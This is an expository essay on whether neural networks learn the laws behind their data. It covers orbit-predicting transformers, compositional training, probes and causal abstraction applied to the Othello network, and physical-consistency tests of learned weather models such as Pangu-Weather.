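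Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned the bins' arrangement only roughly. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from its list of numbers had an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. If the network represents a planet's position imprecisely, it will have difficulty calculating the planet's distance from the star, and therefore the force.

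They tried two remedies in a simpler simulation. Using fewer bins gave the network a better map of space but less precise positions. Giving it the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the need to learn a map, but small errors then built up quickly in free-running generation, and the predicted planet often crashed into the star or flew away. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than those that used bins.

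These networks still did not work as Newton's laws would suggest. When a network was given 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit from the network's internal activity almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$), but it recovered the force less well ($R^2 \approx 0.9$). When a network was given only two positions, the probe recovered the force better ($R^2 \approx 0.999$) than the ellipse ($R^2 \approx 0.9$).

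Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM\,\vec r(t)}{|\vec r(t)|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to calculate something equivalent to the last term.

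For the same reason, finding the force inside this network is weaker evidence than the $R^2$ of 0.999 suggests. Rearranging the equation gives the force's horizontal and vertical parts by adding and subtracting three positions, two that the network receives and one that it predicts, so a linear probe might find those parts in almost any accurate network with this input. The probe's success with the force's overall strength is more informative because that strength is not a simple sum of this kind.

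The remedy also relies on every star in the simulation having the same mass. You can't tell from two positions how strongly a star pulls, so a network handling different stars, as in the original experiment, would need at least a third position. Every orbit in the new data had the same $GM$, so the network couldn't learn from it what happens around a heavier star.

Liu and colleagues make a good case that the original failure was not inevitable for transformers. But their evidence comes from linear probes, which don't show whether their two-position network would learn to predict forces from a few examples, as the inductive bias probe requires.

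### Whether a model that fits ellipses is wrong

Liu and colleagues describe the network with the long memory as a curve-fitter that is "effectively memorizing the training distribution". That seems too harsh, because the network predicted orbits that were not in its training data, and a single planet does move around its star in an ellipse.

If the star's mass is known, the ellipse and the planet's place and direction of travel on it determine the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa. So the two descriptions describe the same states using different quantities. The test with random labels depends only on which inputs share a state, so a network that works with ellipses could pass it. The orbit version of the probe requires more, because it checks whether the network easily learns simple functions of positions, velocities and masses. A network that follows the states correctly might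 still have difficulty learning those functions, because they are complicated in terms of ellipses.

The two descriptions lead to different predictions when something other than the star acts on the orbiting body, such as when a spacecraft briefly fires its engine. Two positions after the burn give a network that calculates forces enough information to predict the new orbit. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from the old and new orbits, so its predictions would probably be wrong until all 100 points came from the new orbit. Comparing the two networks after such a push would be a better test of whether they follow Newton's laws than comparing them on more undisturbed orbits.

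A model that fits ellipses therefore describes undisturbed planets correctly but is wrong as a general account of motion under gravity. It may still be the better choice for forecasting undisturbed orbits. Liu and colleagues found in their experiments that networks with longer memories made more accurate predictions, and attributed this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

### Inferring transitions that were left out

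A model that has learned a system's laws should also be able to fill gaps in its data. Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested this in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, using artificial worlds with 1,024 states. Each world has a few actions that lead from one state to another and follow a simple rule. The rule might be that "right" always undoes "left", so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from state 1 to state 2. Detkov and Thomson left out 5% of the transitions, all of which followed from the rule and the remaining data.

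They trained networks on short paths through these worlds in two ways. In next-state training, the network sees every state along the path, so it can predict each step separately. In compositional training, it sees only the starting state and the actions, so it has to work out where each action leads. The paths were the same in both cases and never included a missing transition.

With next-state training, networks of several designs learned the transitions they had seen but did no better than chance on the missing ones, except in a trivial world where two actions always did the same thing. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training did not help. With compositional training on paths of two actions, the networks got 96% of the missing transitions right on average for three kinds of rule: one action undoes another, the order of two actions doesn't matter, or two actions together equal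 a third. Both methods failed when the rule was that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns the world to its starting state.

In the world where two actions together equal a third, some training paths nearly revealed the answer because they led from the same start to the same end as a missing transition, but in two steps. Without those paths, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, still far above chance.

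Some missing transitions can be inferred only after inferring others. Detkov and Thomson measured how many rounds of inference each one needed in a world where the order of two actions doesn't matter:

| Training | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Compositional, paths of two actions | 95% | 49% | 15% | 5% |

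Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy for two rounds to 95%. So a network can reliably apply a rule to the facts in its training data and still miss most of the rule's more distant consequences. An investigator who tests only the nearest consequences would overestimate how far the network follows the rule.

These worlds are unusual because their states have no features, so a model can make correct inferences only from the rule. In a virtual house with images, next-state training recovered about half of the missing views, but shifting the pixels of the previous image recovered more than 40%. Compositional training recovered 83% when one movement undid another and 93% when the order of movements didn't matter.

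### From small networks to large ones

Most of these results come from small networks trained for a single purpose. The networks in the artificial worlds mostly had about 330,000 parameters, and the largest taxi network had only 1.5 billion. Their training data contained only routes, moves, positions or transitions, whereas a large language model's training data also includes maps, rulebooks and physics textbooks. The experiments show that a network can predict almost perfectly without following its target's states or laws. They can't show how often large general-purpose models have this fault, and small networks don't always have it, as in the successes with artificial Othello games and compositional training.

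The few tests on language models are limited and mostly old. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression score was only 0.21, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the forces on it at ten of those times, without saying that these were forces. The models mostly predicted the other forces badly. This test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all the models in both studies.

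Detkov and Thomson also trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters on facts about family relationships and about who came before or after whom. The models got about 1% of the missing facts right when the sentences named every person along a path. When the sentences left out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", the models got 73% of the missing grandparents and 45% of the missing facts about order right. They still could not infer children from parents, perhaps because a parent can have several children. The effect of the training method therefore extends beyond tiny networks, although 4 billion parameters is still small for a language model.

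The tests also need a list of the target's states, which is available for games and simulated orbits but not for rivers or patients. To test a learned model of the tides at Wilmington, an investigator could look for pairs of days with the same water levels, currents, river flow, wind and channel depth but different weather in the weeks before. If the model's forecasts for the two days differed, it might be wrongly treating one state as two, or it might be using the earlier weather to estimate something unmeasured, such as water stored in the marshes. Comparing the forecasts with the tides that followed would help to decide between these explanations.

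## Examine the model's internal workings

Suppose someone trains a neural network on the full record of water levels at Wilmington, and it forecasts the tides well both before and after the dredging. Besides checking its forecasts against the river, an investigator can record the numbers that the network's units produce while it runs, called its activity, and look for the depth of the channel among them. The search could lead to four findings, each harder to establish than the one before:

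1. The investigator can read the depth off the activity.
2. The network uses the depth, so altering that part of the activity alters the forecast in the right way.
3. The network's steps match a stated process, such as one in which friction weakens the tide less in deeper water.
4. The tides in the river actually work by that process.

Researchers can easily establish only the first and then claim the fourth. The developers of the network that grouped chemical elements as the periodic table does nearly did this.

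### Training a probe

To train a probe, an investigator runs the network on many inputs, records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers $h$, and pairs each list with the true value of the quantity. They then fit the probe, a small predictor, to most of the pairs without changing the network's weights, and test it on the rest. A linear probe calculates one weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with at least one layer of its own.

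A probe can score well even if the model doesn't represent the property the probe is meant to read. The channel at Wilmington got deeper over the decades, so a probe that seems to read depth might be reading the year. A probe can also memorise answers. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe meant to tell nouns from verbs may do well just by memorising which words are nouns and which are verbs. A powerful probe can also work out the property itself. The moves of a board game determine the position, so a good enough probe could work out the position from network activity that only preserves the list of moves.

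Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for memorising. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels follow no rule, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

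For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy. But the check can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. One reason to distrust the measure is that even random labels are easier to learn from activity that records each word's identity, so a high score on them is not due to the probe alone.

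Another control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Anything the probe recovers from that network did not come from training. A third control is to use a simpler probe, which can do less of the calculation itself but may also miss information that the network contains.

### The board inside Othello networks

In Othello, when a player places a disc, any unbroken line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs flips to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves alone, without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the layers.

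| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on artificial games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe could decode the board from the trained network's activity but not from the untrained network's, so training must have added something the probe needed. That could have been a more convenient record of the moves, from which the probe itself computed the board.

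Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, made this less likely by changing the labels. On the network trained with artificial games, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time when it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, compared with 75% when it classified them as black or white. The same player's discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so converting ownership into colour means combining it with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't do that. The earlier linear probe had failed because the investigators chose the wrong variable. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information.

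Even a score of 99.6% needs a baseline for comparison, because someone could guess much of the board without knowing about captures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated how well someone could guess from a board on which no disc ever flips. A linear probe for ownership closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network's activity must contain a lot of information about captures.

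To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues altered its activity in small steps until the probe's output showed that a chosen square had changed. They repeated the alteration in later layers because the network partly restored the original board. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they did not alter its activity.

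They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these boards, compared with 2.59 without the alteration. The training games contained no such boards, so the network can't have memorised which moves are legal on them. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results with a much simpler method, adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity for each change they wanted.

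These experiments are strong evidence that the network uses the board encoded in its activity. But models often don't use information that can be read from their activity. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that probes could read one feature perfectly across many layers of Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model. Altering that feature had the largest effect in layer 5, which the probe scores did not single out. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that some language models' activity reveals which of two events causes the other, even when their yes-or-no answers don't reflect it.

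### From the moves to the board

The Othello network seems to have more than one way of predicting legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested whether it computes the board first and then the moves by finding the earliest layer in which the whole board was right and the earliest in which all the predicted moves were legal. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Yet altering the encoded board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with only 0.11 errors per board.

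OthelloGPT also can't work out the board as a person would, by replaying the game one move at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to carry out successive steps. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that many of its units apply local rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives one example: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is wrong if D4 is empty, because the move then captures nothing along that row, and other parts of the network have to correct the mistake.

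Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict when the unit would be active. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units they examined. They then switched off the units that respond to one particular pattern, such as a diagonal line of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the model's probability for the move fell by more than 99% in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal.

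The effect was specific to the pattern, which supports the rules, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the rules are only part of the explanation. Other researchers have found circuits that track captures across several moves and don't fit local rules. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found that the encodings of different squares and colours share a common structure, so the encoded board is more than 64 unrelated squares.

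For this network, the first two findings are well established and the third only partly. The fourth is easier to assess than it would be for a river, because people wrote the rules of Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the target system to be the process that updates the board after each move, together with the rule for which moves are legal. The network arrives at nearly the same boards by different steps. This difference doesn't matter for the claim that the network keeps track of the board, but it matters a great deal for the claim that it has learned the rule for capturing discs, because a collection of local rules can go wrong in a rare position that none of them covers.

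Information that a network uses for one task may also have little influence on what it learns next. Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello networks, when learning a new task, tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. A good probe score would not have revealed this.

Networks trained on games sometimes rely on more than local rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that it represents the best moves later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of the next move depends heavily on these representations.

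### Causal abstraction

Researchers need a definition of "matching steps" before they can test for the third finding. Many use causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. One starts with a simple higher-level model that has a few named variables. A map $\tau$ translates each state of the network into values of those variables, and a second map $\omega$ translates each intervention $i$ on the network into one on the higher-level model. The higher-level model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention in the chosen set,

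$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{higher-level model after } \omega(i)$$

One example task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. If each object is 0 or 1, the answer is "yes" for (1, 1) and (0, 0), "yes" for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "no" for (1, 1) and (0, 1). A natural higher-level model has two intermediate variables, $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $B_2$ for whether the second does, and it outputs "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.

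Now take a small network, simplified from one that Geiger and colleagues describe. For inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, it has four hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1-x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2-x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3-x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4-x_3)$$

It outputs "yes" if $h_1+h_2 = h_3+h_4$. The map $\tau$ sets $B_1$ to "match" if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0, and to "differ" otherwise. It does the same for $B_2$ with $h_3$ and $h_4$.

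To test the map, run the network on two inputs and transplant part of the activity from one run to the other:

| Run | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | match | differ | no |
| Pairs (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | differ | match | no |
| First run, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the second | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | differ | differ | yes |

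The higher-level model also changes its answer to "yes" when someone sets $B_1$ to "differ" in the first run. The model and the network agree for every other choice of inputs and for transplants of $B_2$, so the higher-level model is an abstraction of this network.

A different network could answer all 16 inputs correctly by adding the four numbers and outputting "yes" if the total is even. Its only hidden unit holds the total, which is 3 in the first run and 1 in the second. Transplanting the total from one run to the other leaves the answer at "no" because both totals are odd, and the unit doesn't represent the first pair separately. The two networks give the same output for every input, so only the intervention distinguishes them.

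In trained networks, a variable seldom has its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers found no such groups in a network trained on a version of this task. The researchers did find the two variables after rotating the network's activity so that each new coordinate was a weighted mixture of many units. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which trains it to make as many interventions as possible give the expected answer.

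### Maps that fit any network

Training the map creates the same danger as training a powerful probe. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under fairly weak conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Every layer must preserve the whole input and be able to lead to every output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps.

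The conditions suggest why this works. If the activity preserves the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate $B_1$ from it, even if the network never does. If some activity leads to each output, the map can translate every intervention into activity that happens to produce the required answer. Newman's objection to shared structure is similar, since almost any target can fit if the relations are chosen freely.

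Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the problem experimentally in Pythia, a family of language models. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana", and trained flexible maps between the models and a simple algorithm for this task. With these maps, the results of nearly all interventions matched the algorithm, even in models with random weights that could not do the task. Linear maps came close to this only in the fully trained model.

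Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they argue that this may explain very little. A good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do with new kinds of input or after further training. For instance, if a child who succeeds with shapes and faces is really comparing two relations, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A map that only fits the cases used to build it doesn't justify such a prediction. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply, because their flexible map mostly failed on sentences with names it had not been trained on.

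Many researchers rely on linear maps to avoid the problem, but these can mislead as well. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how an intervention can connect two things that the network keeps separate. Suppose a network's activity includes a number $g$, which is −1 after "the man" and +1 after "the woman" and which the network never uses in choosing the verb. Another number, $v$, makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. With invented values, the states are

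$$\text{man: } (g, v) = (-1, -0.5), \qquad \text{woman: } (g, v) = (1, -0.5)$$

Both verbs are correctly singular. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates to $g+v$ and $g-v$, apart from a constant factor. Copying only $g+v$ from the woman's sentence into the man's changes that coordinate from −1.5 to 0.5 and leaves $g-v$ at −0.5. In the original coordinates, this gives $g = 0$ and $v = 0.5$, so the verb becomes plural. The intervention makes it look as though the network uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

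The team found this false connection in a real Pythia model, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also found a more plausible one in Llama 3.1, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Their map seemed to locate the part of the model's activity that represents the carried 1. Replacing that part in 27 + 64 with its counterpart from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind usually worked. But when they deleted that part, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. If the model had needed it for carrying, many more sums should have gone wrong. The deletion test is not conclusive either, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

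The Othello results are less open to this objection. Nanda and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board, not to make interventions succeed, and then found that the same directions controlled the model's moves. This could be a coincidence for one square, but that is hard to believe for a whole board. When researchers have trained a map on interventions, a judge should check whether it works on new kinds of input, whether it fails on an untrained network, and whether deleting the supposed variable impairs the model as expected.

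Even a map that passes all these tests describes only the network. As Kieval argues, a claim about the target needs separate evidence, and for the tides at Wilmington that evidence would have to come from the river.

### Agreement between networks

Some researchers hope to learn about the target by comparing networks with one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To measure convergence, researchers give two networks the same examples and record how similar each network's activity is for every pair of examples. The score is high if the same pairs produce similar activity in both networks. The paper found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between examples in one kind of model become more like those in the other.

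Part of that trend could be due to chance. To correct for this, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) randomly shuffled which examples were paired and measured how high the scores still rose. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this correction largely removed the trend in overall similarity. It also reports that larger networks still agreed more about which examples are nearest neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

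In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can itself make the overall trend disappear when researchers report only the best match among many layers. They therefore consider the question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

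Even if the statistics were settled, the networks could all be wrong in the same way. For example, ten networks trained on rain gauge data that wasn't corrected for wind could all learn that windy places are drier than they are. Agreement between networks is better evidence of accuracy when they learned from sources with different faults, because they are then less likely to share a mistake.

Landau and Keren argue that to show what a network represents, researchers would have to identify the part that carries the content, find out what later parts do with it, and explain how it contributes to success and failure at a task. The Othello experiments do much of this for a single network, without comparing it to any other.

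Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who thinks a state's content depends on its function and that a system can acquire functions through learning. This gives a reason to think part of the Othello network's activity represents who owns a square, because it contributes that information to predicting legal moves. The answer is less clear for the rain networks. They were trained to match the gauges, so their internal states may represent gauge readings instead of rainfall. Those states could then be accurate about the gauges, and the user would be mistaken in taking them to be about rain.

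## A worked case: weather forecasting models

Weather models can go through nearly all of these tests. Physicists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, new observations arrive every few hours, and anyone can download several of the leading learned models. A physics-based model solves the equations on a grid in short time steps. Pangu-Weather, which researchers at Huawei published in 2023, has no such equations. It is a transformer that receives the temperature, humidity, wind and pressure pattern of the whole globe, $x(t)$, and returns the same quantities some hours later:

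$$x(t+\Delta t) = N(x(t))$$

Pangu-Weather forecasts further ahead by free-running generation, in which it uses each forecast as the input for the next. It was trained on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced ERA5 by combining observations with short physics-based forecasts. Most of the studies below also treat ERA5 as the truth, so they test how well a model matches that reconstruction rather than the actual weather.

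### Forecast error and blurred storms

Forecasters often score a model by its root-mean-square error or its anomaly correlation. The anomaly correlation compares the forecast's departures from normal weather for the place and season with the departures that occurred. A perfect forecast scores 1, and 0.6 is a common lower limit for useful skill. On scores like these, the best learned models beat the best physics-based ones for many quantities and run thousands of times faster.

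However, squared error favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 metres per second to one of two towns. Each is equally likely to be hit, and the other will have winds of 10. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time and otherwise wrong by 20 at both, so its mean squared error is 200. A forecast of 20 at both towns is wrong by 10 at each, so its mean squared error is 100, even though it describes weather that cannot happen. Pangu-Weather's developers trained it on absolute error, which has a similar effect. With three equally likely towns, forecasting no storm anywhere gives the lowest expected absolute error.

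*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) gives the example of Typhoon Doksuri. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hectopascals (hPa), ECMWF's physics-based model predicted 957, and the true value was 944. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) examined Storm Ciarán, which hit north-west Europe that November. The learned models predicted weaker peak winds than the physics-based ones. This difference remained after the researchers smoothed every forecast to a resolution of about one degree, so the learned models were missing more than the finest detail.

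### Conservation, spectra and balance

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, checked a year of ten-day forecasts for three kinds of physical consistency.

Conservation checks track global totals. Almost no dry air enters or leaves the atmosphere within ten days, so the total mass of dry air should stay the same. Water evaporates and rains out, so its total should follow the trend in ERA5.

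Spectral checks split the wind into waves of different lengths and add up the kinetic energy in each. The effective resolution is the wavelength at which a forecast first has less than half of ERA5's energy.

Balance checks compare quantities that physics ties together. Away from the equator, the Earth's rotation turns moving air until it flows along the contours of a pressure map instead of straight into the low. The wind in this geostrophic balance is

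$$V_g = \frac{g}{f}\,\frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x}$$

where $\Delta z/\Delta x$ is the slope of a surface of equal pressure, $g$ is gravity and $f$ grows with latitude. In hydrostatic balance, a layer's thickness depends on its temperature. Warming the air between the 850 and 500 hPa levels by one degree should thicken that layer by about 15.5 metres.

Real air departs slightly from both balances, especially in storms. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore subtracted ERA5's departure from each model's. A negative score means the forecast is more balanced than ERA5, which is also a fault. The table gives results at day ten, with the hydrostatic scores converted to metres. HRES is ECMWF's physics-based model, and NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves equations for large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest.

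| | HRES | NeuralGCM | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in total water, % a day | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.27 | +0.18 | not available |
| Effective resolution, km | 112 | 315 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 |
| Excess geostrophic imbalance, m/s | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 28.8 |
| Excess hydrostatic imbalance, m | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −3.4 |

HRES and NeuralGCM retained energy at every scale down to the finest waves their grids allowed. NeuralGCM also conserved dry air almost perfectly, but that is weak evidence in its favour because the calculation took surface pressure, which determines nearly all of the total mass, from ERA5. The negative hydrostatic scores probably come from smoothing, which removes real imbalances along with real detail.

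Bonavita had found similar blurring in Pangu-Weather, whose forecasts lacked energy in waves shorter than 500 to 700 kilometres. He concluded that the blurring partly explained its good error scores. He also found that its winds were closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5's, whereas Kasteleyn and colleagues found that they were further from it. Bonavita averaged over three days and left out latitudes within 20 degrees of the equator, while Kasteleyn and colleagues left out only those within 10 degrees. At 10 degrees, an error in the slope changes the calculated wind nearly five times as much as at 55 degrees, which may explain part of the disagreement.

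Noise can upset a balance as badly as blurring can. Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model*, studied Bris, a Norwegian model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, during a storm that struck the Netherlands in July 2023. Its forecast error was relatively low, but it disrupted several balances, mainly because its output contained fine-scale noise. Under the formula for $V_g$, a one-metre error in the height difference between points five kilometres apart at 55 degrees north implies a false wind of about 16 metres per second, yet an error of that size hardly affects an error score for a surface more than five kilometres up.

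Physical consistency and skill can improve together. In *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of FuXi, one of which had its moisture, rainfall and temperature adjusted after each step so that the global budgets balanced. This version conserved mass and energy better and also made better forecasts, particularly of rain. But because the correction forces the global totals to balance, correct totals don't show that the network has learned the conservation law. They also don't show that the water is in the right places, because the correction multiplies a quantity by the same factor across the globe.

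### Disturbing the model's atmosphere

In 2023, meteorologists reached apparently opposite conclusions about Pangu-Weather. While Bonavita was finding missing energy and weakened balances, Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, found that it responded realistically to disturbances. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere $\bar x$, which is smoother than any day in the training data. The network would normally change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

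$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - [N(\bar x) - \bar x] + f$$

Without a disturbance, the state stays at $\bar x$. Any departure from $\bar x$ is therefore a response to the disturbance, which is either a steady push $f$ or a change to the starting state.

In the first experiment, $f$ warmed the tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C a day. Waves spread from there towards higher latitudes, as theory predicts. A disturbance over the western Pacific grew into realistic storms. Weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic died out, but those deeper than about 5 hPa intensified into hurricanes. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour from a strong one, it decayed.

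The remaining experiment, the hardest to pass by imitating past weather, lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 metres over part of the Pacific but left the air at rest. This combination hardly ever occurs outside the tropics. After one hour, air was moving towards the low at 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had reached 10 metres per second and turned clockwise. After six, it flowed almost along the contours, as balanced winds do, and the low had partly filled. A network that simply replaced strange inputs with typical weather would also have ended up with balanced winds, but it is harder to see why it would have gone through the right stages first, especially as separately trained networks made the one-, three- and six-hour forecasts.

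Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training ruled that out. They describe the agreement with theory as qualitative and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

Also in 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig reported that Pangu-Weather lacks the butterfly effect. In simple chaotic systems, a small error $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$ and reaches size $E$ after a time $\ln(E/\varepsilon)/\lambda$. Each tenfold reduction in the starting error therefore extends the forecast by the same amount, without limit. In the real atmosphere, errors at small scales grow fastest and spread to larger scales, so each reduction gains less time than the one before. If the first reduction gained four days and each later one gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed eight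 days. In Pangu-Weather, tiny errors grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. In 2026, Selz and Craig found the same fault in several other learned models, including NeuralGCM.

These findings are compatible because Hakim and Masanam's disturbances were large, while Selz and Craig's most revealing ones were minute. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that large errors grow in much the same way in learned and physics-based models. The claim that Pangu-Weather "encodes realistic physics" is therefore well supported for large-scale weather systems but wrong for the growth of very small errors.

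### Probabilistic models

Newer models produce many possible forecasts from one starting state. Developers train them to match the whole range of outcomes, which removes most of the reward for blurring. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson et al., 2026) compared 50 forecasts from each of four such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Three of the models (GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3) had realistic amounts of energy at every scale. But energy at small scales should decline over the following days as it passes to larger ones, and in GenCast and AIFS-ENS it built up instead. NeuralGCM's probabilistic version showed the expected decline but had too little small-scale energy to begin with. So a model can have the right amount of energy at each scale and still misrepresent how energy moves between scales.

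Chen and colleagues inferred the transfer from changes in the amount of energy at each scale. A model that destroyed small-scale energy would show the same decline. NeuralGCM does filter out some of its shortest waves, so its apparent success is uncertain. All the forecasts also started from the same day in June 2021.

The evidence about the butterfly effect comes mostly from NeuralGCM. At wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, its forecasts started out very similar and should have diverged quickly, but they did not. The other three models had nearly the maximum spread at that scale from the first forecast step, so their spread could not grow rapidly.

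### Supplying the correct temperature

In 1969, the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues asked whether winds can be worked out from a record of temperatures alone. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) tested this with four learned models in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*. They let each model run freely for 30 days, by which time its forecast no longer matched the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced only its temperatures with the true ones every six hours. If the model has learned the physical links, correct temperatures should correct the thickness of the air layers, then the slopes of the pressure surfaces, and finally the winds. They also ran the test in reverse, supplying the correct winds.

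| Model | Fall in east–west wind error, given true temperatures | Fall in temperature error, given true winds |
|---|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 42% | 71% |
| Aurora | 39% | 69% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 18% | 55% |
| GraphCast | Weakest of the four; error rose near the equator | 28% |

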